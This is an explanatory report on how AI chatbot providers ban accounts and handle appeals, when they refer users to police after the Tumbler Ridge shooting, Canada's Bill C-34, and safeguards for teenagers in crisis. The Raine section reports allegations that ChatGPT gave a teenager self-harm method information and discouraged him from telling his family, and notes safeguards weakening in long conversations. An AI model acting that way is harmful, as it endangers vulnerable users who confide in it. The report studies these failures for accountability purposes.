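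Checking identity documents makes it harder for banned users to return, but it can also lead to wrongful bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes complaints from users whom Anthropic had required to upload an identity document and scan their faces. They said the company banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who had paid for his subscription two days earlier. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand but not in Russia, and its published policy restricts access by country, not nationality. Anthropic had not commented, and the only evidence is users' own posts, so the reason for the bans remains unclear.

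### What a banned user learns

Another of these users, in Georgia, published the letter he received from Anthropic. The company told him that its systems had detected "a large number of signals associated with your account" that violated the usage policy, and that its team had reviewed them, but it didn't name the violation. The letter may have been accurate, since the usage policy forbids using Claude from an unsupported country. But if bans follow an upload immediately, staff are very unlikely to have studied the document first, though they may have reviewed other signals earlier.

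Users find it much harder to appeal a ban when they don't know the reason for it. If Anthropic told the man in New Zealand that it believed he lived in Russia, he could send his visa and a recent electricity bill. Without the reason, he has to guess what he did wrong and might spend his appeal defending his prompts. Clear explanations would help Anthropic too, because its reviewers would receive evidence about the point in dispute.

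The other providers don't promise much more. The table draws on the help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic and on the *Terms of Service* (2026) of Grok's provider, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). The entries for Google come from two customers' forum posts, *Google AI Pro subscriber* and *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”*. These posts are about Google's developer tools and cloud service, so the entries may not apply to the Gemini chatbot.

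| Provider | Notice of a ban | How to appeal | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Email | Link in the email, or an online form | Asks for account details and any relevant context |
| Anthropic | Letter, which may cite only the usage policy | Form that the user reaches by logging in to the banned account | User can delete the account and usually export data |
| Google | Message citing the terms of service | Through the product or cloud console | One customer, promised a reply in two business days, was still waiting after 14 days |
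| SpaceXSI | May give none | Email to customer support | No refund unless the law requires one; removed users may not return |

SpaceXSI reserves the most freedom to end a person's access. Where the law allows, it can do so for "any reason", including business reasons, or for no reason. Users in Europe have additional terms. Anthropic's approach is better in one important respect, because banned users can normally still export their work, although the company may restrict this for some violations.

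Some users of OpenAI's forum say they had to appeal bans without being told what they had done wrong. In *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a software developer in Kazakhstan wrote that OpenAI had closed his organisation's account in March 2026 without naming a violation. He answered questions from an AI support agent, and OpenAI rejected his appeal in less than a day and ruled out any further appeal.

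The user who posted *Account Deactivated* quoted a July 2026 rejection in which OpenAI upheld its decision to issue "a warning", although it had deactivated the account. Outsiders can't tell whether either user deserved a ban, and someone who had committed fraud could write an equally angry post. But if the second user quoted the reply correctly, the person or system that sent it got the penalty wrong, which is hard to reconcile with a careful review.

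### What the appeal figures can show

Anthropic counted 1.1 million account bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it counted 11.4 million, more than sixteen times as many as in the first half of 2025. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
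|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each grew almost eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Anthropic may have become less careful when banning people or more careful when reviewing appeals. The reasons for bans may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of the usage policy alone, but by January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on countries. Users can show that Anthropic was wrong about where they live more easily than they can show it was wrong about what they intended. Anthropic doesn't break the figures down by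 reason, so outsiders can't check whether the reasons changed.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor guide to the share of bans that are wrong, because more than 96% of bans in the first half of 2026 drew no appeal. Many of those accounts probably belonged to spammers, but others may have belonged to innocent people who gave up. Two companies could both publish exactly Anthropic's figures and never reverse a deserved ban, yet differ greatly in the share of their bans that are wrong.

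| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 11.4 million | 11.4 million |
| Wrongful bans | 60,000 | 1,140,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful bans | 44,000 | 210,000 |
| Appeals against deserved bans | 354,000 | 188,000 |
| Reversals | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of wrongful bans reversed | 70% | 4% |

A low share of successful appeals can mean that a company's bans were accurate or that its appeal process is weak. For example, 10.6% of appeals could succeed both at Company A, which bans accurately and reverses nearly every wrongful ban that users appeal, and at Company B, which gets one ban in ten wrong and rejects four out of five justified appeals. Similarly, a rising share can mean that a company is correcting more of its wrongful bans or that it is making more of them.

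An audit could distinguish the two companies. Reviewers who didn't know the original grounds for the bans would examine a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about five wrongful bans at Company A and about 100 at Company B. The audit would cost very little compared with making 11.4 million bans.

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the European Union's Digital Services Act, overturned more than three-quarters of the moderation decisions it reviewed from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, according to MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025). That rate may overstate how often platforms make mistakes, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to seek an outside review. The centre also complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently,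 and a platform that doesn't defend a decision may lose even if it was right. Still, the result suggests that outside reviewers may find many mistakes that a company's own reviewers would let stand.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* lists six social media platforms and no chatbots among the services the centre covers, so a banned chatbot user can't take a case there. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the Act applies to only some features of Claude's website, so a user's rights may depend on which feature she was using.

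OpenAI may not provide comparable figures soon. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company has not committed to including account bans or automatically ended chats in its planned Community Safety Report.

### Which procedures people accept

Tyler's research in Chicago suggests that people will accept a decision they dislike if the authority treats them fairly. Researchers have tested versions of this idea on social media, with mixed results.

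In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions, randomly attributing each to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Each participant saw several of these attributions, so the researchers could compare the same person's reactions. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to do best because they are independent of the company and represent its users. Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more to its perceived legitimacy than who they were told had made it.

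This may not contradict Tyler, because the participants were judging decisions about other people's posts from a short description. Nobody had listened to them or treated them rudely, so the study left out much of what Tyler means by fair treatment. The result is a bigger problem for Huang, who hopes that moderators can make hard decisions acceptable through good justifications and public participation. If people mostly judge a process by whether they like its results, a company may gain more legitimacy by correcting wrongful bans than by explaining bans better.

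*"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several ways of appealing automated moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the appeals improved participants' ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision seemed or how much control they felt. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision, but many also objected to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency or content moderation itself. An appeal form can't do much about those objections if the company will only reconsider whether it applied its own rule correctly.

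Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts (*"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"*, 2019). Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again, as were those who had read the community's rules.

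In a companion study, *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, a useful finding for a company that bans millions of accounts. But neither Reddit study was an experiment. Moderators who explain removals may also write clearer rules and make fewer mistakes, which could account for some of the difference.

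All of this research concerns social media, and chatbot bans differ in ways that could make procedure matter more. Losing an account that holds one's work is much worse than having a post removed. Reddit users can also see what their community tolerates, whereas chatbot users never see other people's conversations. Dai and colleagues summarise studies of chatbot refusals, which also found that people prefer an explanation, but a user who is refused loses only one answer.

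Chatbot providers could use an expert panel, the most popular option in the Facebook experiment, if users could choose to show the panel their conversations. The novelist might gladly let three outsiders read her manuscript to get her account back, but someone banned over messages about his marriage might prefer to lose the account.

### Remedies and the risk of evasion

In her report on human rights and moderation, Wisniak treats an effective remedy as a right. Under the UN principles, a company that causes harm should stop it, prevent it from happening again, and give people a way to complain. Wisniak suggests that companies could use language models to tell users more precisely why they acted against them, for example by marking the offending moments in an hour-long video. A chatbot provider could identify the conversation and the rule it broke. She would also let companies use models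 to sort appeals but not to decide them, since software that reviews other software's decisions could repeat the same mistakes.

The second proposal looks affordable. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, and 46 people working eight hours a day could read them all if each appeal took ten minutes. The hardest cases would take longer.

Precise explanations are riskier, as Wisniak acknowledges, because a model's stated reasons can be made up. A user who appeals against a made-up reason has wasted the appeal. Providers could avoid this by recording the rule and the relevant messages at the time of the ban and sending those to the user, instead of using a model to reconstruct the reason afterwards. This is harder when a shop's chatbot blocks a customer because of the provider's filter, since the shop may not know the reason and the provider may not know who the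 customer is.

Providers can reply that detailed reasons help people evade enforcement. If OpenAI told a fraudster which phrase had exposed him, he could remove it and try again from another account. Someone with a hundred accounts could let a few be banned to learn how the system works. The Reddit results don't rule this out, because fewer removals after an explanation could mean that users had learned either to follow the rules or to avoid detection.

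The concern that explanations help evaders is a strong reason not to reveal detection methods, but a much weaker reason not to name the rule. A user told "We believe you are using Claude from Russia" knows what to disprove, but not how Anthropic reached that conclusion. Evaders can already learn a lot from refusals by rephrasing a request until the model answers. If a reviewer mistook an honest user's novel for a real plan, telling her so wouldn't teach her anything dangerous.

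The Digital Services Act requires the services it covers to give specific reasons for most restrictions, but exempts deceptive commercial material posted in bulk. A chatbot provider could likewise send spam networks a standard notice and tell other banned users the rule, date and conversation involved. It might still have to delay the reasons in a few cases where it fears violence, because a man who learns that his messages about a former colleague led to the ban may attack the colleague before the police reach him.

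## When providers report users to the police

Banning a user doesn't alert anyone outside the company. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of a 17-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and didn't contact the police. Eight months later she killed eight people. Much of the debate since then about when providers should report users to the police has focused on this case, although some of the facts are still disputed.

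### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI admitted the main facts in a letter from its vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, sixteen days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation and closed the account, but they didn't identify the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold for referral required.

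OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed her second account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

On 10 February 2026 she shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to the local secondary school and killed five pupils and a staff member before killing herself. About two dozen other people were hurt.

*The Wall Street Journal* also reported on the debate inside OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, but management decided against it.

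Other organisations besides OpenAI had warnings about her. She had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. The police had answered several calls about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner. US prosecutors have also charged an American man with conspiracy, alleging that he discussed the attack with her in private messages on the chat service Discord from November 2025 and never told the police.

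### The dispute over who decided

In April 2026 the families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that OpenAI's investigators concluded the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force.

On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints. According to Bond's NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the complaints allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators and that Altman approved the decision. The team handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane. British Columbia's government sued the company later that month.

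One of the complaints makes the allegation about Lehane "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral. Altman has apologised to the town for OpenAI's failure to alert the police.

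The answer affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If its staff applied the threshold honestly and the case fell short, the threshold was probably too high. If the investigators thought the case met the threshold and executives overruled them, a lower threshold wouldn't help much, because executives could overrule the next recommendation too. OpenAI would instead need a rule that lets investigators refer cases themselves, or at least a written record of who rejected their advice and why.

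### The old test and the new one

A company spokeswoman told the *Journal* that a referral in June 2025 would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Gizmodo reported a similar rule, under which reviewers could tell the police about a user who posed an imminent threat to other people.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI made its criteria more flexible after working with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. OpenAI now recognises that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She says OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the revised criteria. By April 2026 OpenAI was also describing a separate stage for the most serious cases, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria.

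Suppose the man with a grudge against a former colleague also tells ChatGPT that he has bought a gun and that people will soon understand. He hasn't named a day or said what the gun is for. Reviewers would probably have counted those gaps against a referral under the old criteria, but the new criteria let them consider the whole pattern.

But the risk still has to be "imminent and credible", and imminence is a strange requirement to keep after Tumbler Ridge, where the attack came eight months after the ban. If "imminent" means within days or weeks, even a reviewer who knew the attack was coming would have had to conclude in June 2025 that it wasn't imminent. Either OpenAI now uses the word loosely, or it thinks the account looked more urgent than it was. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company hasn't published examples of cases that meet the requirement and cases that don't.

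The new criteria may have existed before the shooting, since O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had brought in the experts "several months ago". If so, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't mention any such search. It would have taken fairly little work, because reviewers had already read those conversations, and it might have turned up this account before the shooting.

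O'Leary also promised to set up a direct line to the Canadian police and to regularly reassess the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to detect violence. The direct line could matter a good deal because a company in San Francisco may know little more than a user's email address and approximate location, and someone has to get that information to an officer in the right town.

### What 200 referrals can show

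OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. The company had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so even if it has gained none since, it referred roughly one user in four million over the quarter. Referrals are very rare, but whether they are too rare depends on how many users were dangerous, which nobody knows.

Rijo notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell from the 200 referrals whether the new criteria changed anything.

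OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

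If those dates are right, his detention began around 20 June, so his referral wasn't one of the 200. The referral may still have saved a child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is a serious objection, because a remark that looks like a plan on its own can look like a bitter joke, or a response to the chatbot's suggestion, when read alongside the replies.

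Even a list of arrests wouldn't show how well the referrals work, because an arrest doesn't prove that the person would have attacked anyone, and a police visit may prevent an attack without leading to an arrest. A better check would also cover the users whom OpenAI banned for violence but didn't refer. If the police later arrested several of them for violent crimes, the threshold for referral would look too high. If they arrested none out of many thousands, Tumbler Ridge would look more like an exception.

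OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. The company's report for the previous six months lists ten, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of those ten. These figures don't measure referrals, because the authorities making the requests already knew about an emergency, and a referral matters most when they don't.

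### Other providers' rules

It is harder to find out when other providers would call the police. Google's long-standing policy on government requests allows it to give an agency information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and includes school shootings as an example. But the policy mainly covers replies to the authorities, not reports Google makes on its own initiative. Meta says in its rules on violent content that it works with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. It wrote those rules for social media and doesn't explain in them how it would treat a private conversation with its chatbot.

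Anthropic and xAI have reserved a general right in their privacy policies to share data to protect people's safety. This allows them to report users to the police but doesn't commit them to doing so. Users who read the policies learn that the police might see their conversations, but not what would lead to a report.

As a result, two people who write the same thing to two chatbots may be treated very differently, and neither can find out in advance what the provider will do. A common standard would help. O'Leary offered to work with the Canadian government and the rest of the industry on best practices for referrals, though companies that write their own standard may well choose one that is easy to meet.

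### The case for reporting sooner

People who commit mass shootings often reveal their plans beforehand. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 such attackers and found that nearly half had told someone. *Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, examined 67 plots against American schools, all of which failed because people noticed worrying behaviour and reported it. This study covers only plots that were stopped, so it shows that reporting can prevent attacks but not how often it does.

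A chatbot may now be where some of these people reveal themselves, and then nobody but the provider can report it. The police can also combine a referral with what they already know. OpenAI's reviewers presumably had no idea that officers had been to the user's home that spring or had seized guns there. An officer with the conversations and the police file together might have judged the danger quite differently, and might have objected to returning the guns. (According to a relative, the police returned them only about a month before the attack.)

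The different sizes of the possible mistakes also favour a lower threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack someone, *s* the chance that a police visit would prevent it, and *N* the number of needless visits that would be an acceptable price for preventing one attack. When attacks are rare, a referral is worth making if

*p* × *s* × *N* > 1.

If the police would stop one attack in five, and 1,000 needless visits are acceptable to prevent one attack, the provider should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above one in 200. That is far below the level of risk most people would call credible, and 199 of every 200 people at that level would never have attacked anybody. A threshold can therefore be reasonable even if nearly all the people referred would have done nothing.

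### The case against

The same formula can count against a lower threshold, because *p* may be tiny. Warren, Mullen and colleagues (2008), in *Threats to Kill*, followed 613 people in the Australian state of Victoria after a court had convicted them of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years 3% had committed a homicide. These were people whose threats were serious enough for a criminal conviction, so the share among chatbot users who write something alarming must be much smaller. (On the other hand, 44% of those in the study had a further conviction for violence, so a visit that prevents no killing may still prevent an assault.)

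The following figures are invented. Suppose that in one year a provider's reviewers find 100,000 users alarming, that ten of them will carry out an attack unless stopped, and that the police stop one in five of the attackers they hear about.

| Whom the provider refers | Users referred | Future attackers among them | Attacks prevented | Needless visits per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
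| Only those who state a target, means and time | 200 | 2 | 0.4 | 495 |
| Those whose overall pattern suggests a plan | 2,000 | 5 | 1 | 1,995 |
| Everyone whom reviewers find alarming | 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 49,995 |

Dropping the requirement for a stated target, means and time leads to about 3,000 more needless visits for each additional attack prevented. Moving from there to referring everyone leads to about 98,000 more for each additional attack prevented. The actual number would be higher, because officers with 100,000 referrals to investigate would probably stop fewer than one attacker in five. Someone who would accept 5,000 needless visits to prevent one attack should therefore support the kind of change that OpenAI has made, but oppose going much further.

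A needless police visit can also do harm. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old woman, during a wellness check. In April 2025 police in Florida killed Alex Taylor, a man with serious mental illness who had become attached to a character he spoke to through ChatGPT. His father had called the police and told them his son was ill. Neither case began with a provider's referral, but a referral would often send armed officers to someone who is confused or frightened, with a warning that the person may be violent.

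Most police visits end without anyone getting hurt, and some lead to treatment, but a police record of the visit may affect an innocent person for years. If the novelist's scene about a rifle in a concert hall brought two officers to her door, she could show them the manuscript, but she would probably hesitate to ask a chatbot for help with the sequel. Police could also be sent to the wrong person's home if someone else shares the account or has broken into it.

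A lower threshold for reporting reduces privacy even when the police visit nobody, because staff have to read more conversations to find the borderline cases. Users who know that the police may see what they write may also stop confiding. Some will tell a friend or a doctor instead, which could be an improvement, but others will tell nobody, and the provider will lose the chance to calm them down or suggest help.

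No good evidence yet shows how many chatbot users would keep violent thoughts to themselves if their provider might report them to the police. The closest comparison comes from psychotherapy. Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn people about dangerous patients, and found that homicides rose by about 5%. If the laws caused the rise, patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided treating violent people. But states differ in many other ways, and one study can't rule out all of those differences as explanations. The comparison is also limited because chatbot users know much less about their provider's rules than therapists know about the law.

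On balance, these arguments support the flexible criteria, provided that trained people read the whole conversation before deciding. They don't support referring users automatically, or referring everyone who writes emotionally about violence. The police may also not always be the right people to respond. An unarmed crisis team might be better for a distressed man who has made no plan, though many towns don't have one, and a company on another continent would struggle to know which do.

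### What therapists must do

The therapists' duty arose from a murder in California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he seemed rational and let him go, and the psychologist's superior ordered the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

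In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people from their patients as well as a duty to keep secrets. A therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or who should have concluded it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, for example by warning them or calling the police. Justice William Clark, dissenting, predicted that patients would stop confiding and that therapists would have too many harmless people locked up.

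The court accepted that therapists can't predict violence reliably, and judged them by whether they had acted as a competent professional would. A chatbot provider could face the same standard. A court would then ask whether its reviewers were trained, had enough time and followed sound criteria, not only whether they guessed right. The case also shows that telling the police may not be enough, since the campus police knew about Poddar and released him.

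A therapist, however, meets a patient, knows his name, can ask what he meant and can see him again the next week. A provider has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers read a transcript without speaking to the person who wrote it. Reviewers do have the exact words, which a therapist has to remember. But no profession has yet agreed on how to assess danger from a conversation with a machine, so a court would have little in the way of a standard for judging reviewers' decisions.

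The duty also fits poorly when there is no obvious person to warn. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a youth who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The county warned no one, and he killed a small boy. The same court decided that the county had no duty to warn, because the threat hadn't identified a victim. California later wrote a similar limit into its law on therapists, which requires a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The RCMP has said that the Tumbler Ridge attacker didn't target particular people at the school, so even a therapist in California might have had no duty to warn in a case like hers, depending on what she had said.

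The approach of Canada's Supreme Court may suit providers better. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999) it allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a defendant's plan to kill sex workers in Vancouver, although the defendant had described it in a confidential interview arranged by his lawyer. The court asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the likely harm was death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. It said a threat could be imminent without a particular date if it was serious and clear enough to create a sense of urgency. OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to police would be easier to understand under that reading. The judgment permits disclosure but doesn't create a general duty to disclose.

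### What the law requires of providers

Canada doesn't yet require chatbot providers to report threats of violence, and the bill its government introduced after the shooting wouldn't clearly require it either. Under the first-reading text of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), a new Digital Safety Commission would have to publish guidelines on when a provider "should" notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.

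This standard is considerably lower than OpenAI's, because suspicion usually takes less evidence than credibility and the danger needn't be imminent. The Tumbler Ridge account would probably have met it, since OpenAI's staff were worried enough to debate calling the police. But the guidelines use the word "should," so they are only a recommendation. The bill also explicitly does not require providers to search conversations for harmful content, so a company that searched less would have fewer conversations to report.

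The bill sets firmer duties for how the chatbot responds and what the provider publishes. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Each provider would have to publish a safety plan with its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications it had made. It would describe the circumstances of those notifications to the Commission but omit them from the public version to protect investigations.

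Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also reads the bill as requiring companies to disclose policies and statistics, not to report incidents. Even this would be an improvement, because Canadians could compare OpenAI's criteria with Google's, and a company with no criteria would have to disclose that it has none.

Critics worry about pressure to report too much. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that vague obligations and penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue will make companies excessively careful. The penalties seem unlikely to apply directly to a decision not to call the police, because the bill doesn't require companies to call. But the penalties could easily lead companies to make chatbots end too many harmless conversations. A company might also over-report for fear of lawsuits, since a victim's lawyer could use the guidelines as evidence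 of what a careful provider would have done.

A binding duty would also raise a constitutional problem. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. That right limits the state, so it generally doesn't stop a company from reading its own users' conversations. But if a law ordered the company to search them and send the results to the police, a court might decide that the company was searching on the state's behalf. The voluntary wording of the guidelines probably reduces this risk.

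The bill exempts private messages between people on social media from the operators' duties, but has no such exemption for private conversations with a chatbot. If it had been law in early 2026, the duties would have covered what the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote to ChatGPT, but probably not the Discord messages in which, according to prosecutors, she discussed the attack with another person. Many users regard their chatbot conversations as just as private as messages to another person, though lawmakers may have good reasons to protect conversations between two people more strongly.

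In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to promptly inform the authorities if they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. This includes crimes that are likely to happen, and the threat need not be imminent. It is unclear whether a private chat counts as hosted information, and Anthropic maintains that the Act covers only some features of Claude's website. If courts decide that the Act covers private chats, providers may have to report some European users whom they wouldn't report elsewhere.

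US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about, but does not require them to report threats. The Stored Communications Act allows but does not require companies that carry or store messages to disclose them in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The laws on companion chatbots that California and New York passed in 2025 require protocols for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, but not reports to the police about threats to others. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, and that the only people who currently examine their safety systems also profit from them.

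Canada may not have working rules for some time. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in June that the legislation couldn't come soon enough, although it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). By 5 December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which expected to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) quotes an opposition MP as saying the government estimated that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue guidance. Even if Parliament passes the bill in the spring of 2027, providers will probably still be using their own thresholds in Canada well into 2028.

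## Protections for teenagers and people in crisis

OpenAI has built protections for users who may hurt themselves, separate from its police referrals, which concern users who may hurt other people. It has added most of these protections since the parents of a 16-year-old sued it in August 2025.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a teenager from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon confided suicidal thoughts to it. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

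Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. The parents say OpenAI had removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide, and had told the model to "assume best intentions", which made it slower to direct users to crisis services. They also accuse the company of cutting short its safety tests to release GPT-4o early.

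In November 2025 OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had broken the terms of service by using ChatGPT for self-harm. The case is ongoing, and other families and several states have since brought their own cases.

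Both accounts of the safeguards could be true. ChatGPT may have recommended help 100 times while nobody at OpenAI looked at the flags. That would fit *The New York Times*'s report that in early 2025 the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. A test that scored each reply separately would count those recommendations as 100 successes. The argument about the terms of service is much weaker, at least as a defence of the safeguards, because the safeguards are meant for people who use a chatbot to plan self-harm.

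### Helplines and crisis replies

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published an account of how ChatGPT should respond to users in crisis. Since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and encourage the user to get help. ChatGPT refers Americans to the 988 crisis line, Britons to the Samaritans and people elsewhere to an online directory. Classifiers block replies that break these rules, and their settings are stricter for minors.

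OpenAI admitted that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so it might suggest a helpline at first and later give a harmful answer.

The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026 by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. On 18 August, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra settings, instructions and classifiers for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT that summer, and it repeated its tests on teen accounts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all.

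A child safety group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, counted failures in five areas. In its own summary, the group criticises the parental alerts, crisis support, friend-like conversation, study tools and age estimates.

According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the group combines the severity of each harm with its likelihood, and even an "infrequent" harm counts as unacceptable if it is severe. The rating therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT usually responds badly, or that a teenager would be safer with a search engine.

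For the crisis tests, the group wrote 390 prompts about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of them should include a crisis resource. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded whether each reply mentioned particular kinds of help.

| The reply mentioned | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis helpline | 33% | 23% |
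| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts, so it could easily be chance. The fall in helplines is larger, about 20 prompts, but the change varied by topic. For depression, the share of replies with a helpline dropped from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm it dropped from 88% to 77%, while for substance use it rose from 4% to 58%. ChatGPT seems to have moved away from giving phone numbers and towards telling teenagers to talk to an adult. That is good advice unless the teenager is afraid of their parents.

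Common Sense Media expects a product to offer some resource in at least 95% of clear crises. ChatGPT did so in 88% of those involving suicide and self-harm, both before and after the launch.

The group's clinicians judged much of ChatGPT's advice sound, and ChatGPT generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or help teenagers hide an eating disorder. But after the launch, only 13% of its replies to serious prompts contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint right now, compared with nearly all of them before. The replies were also about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one, even though the product was aimed at younger users.

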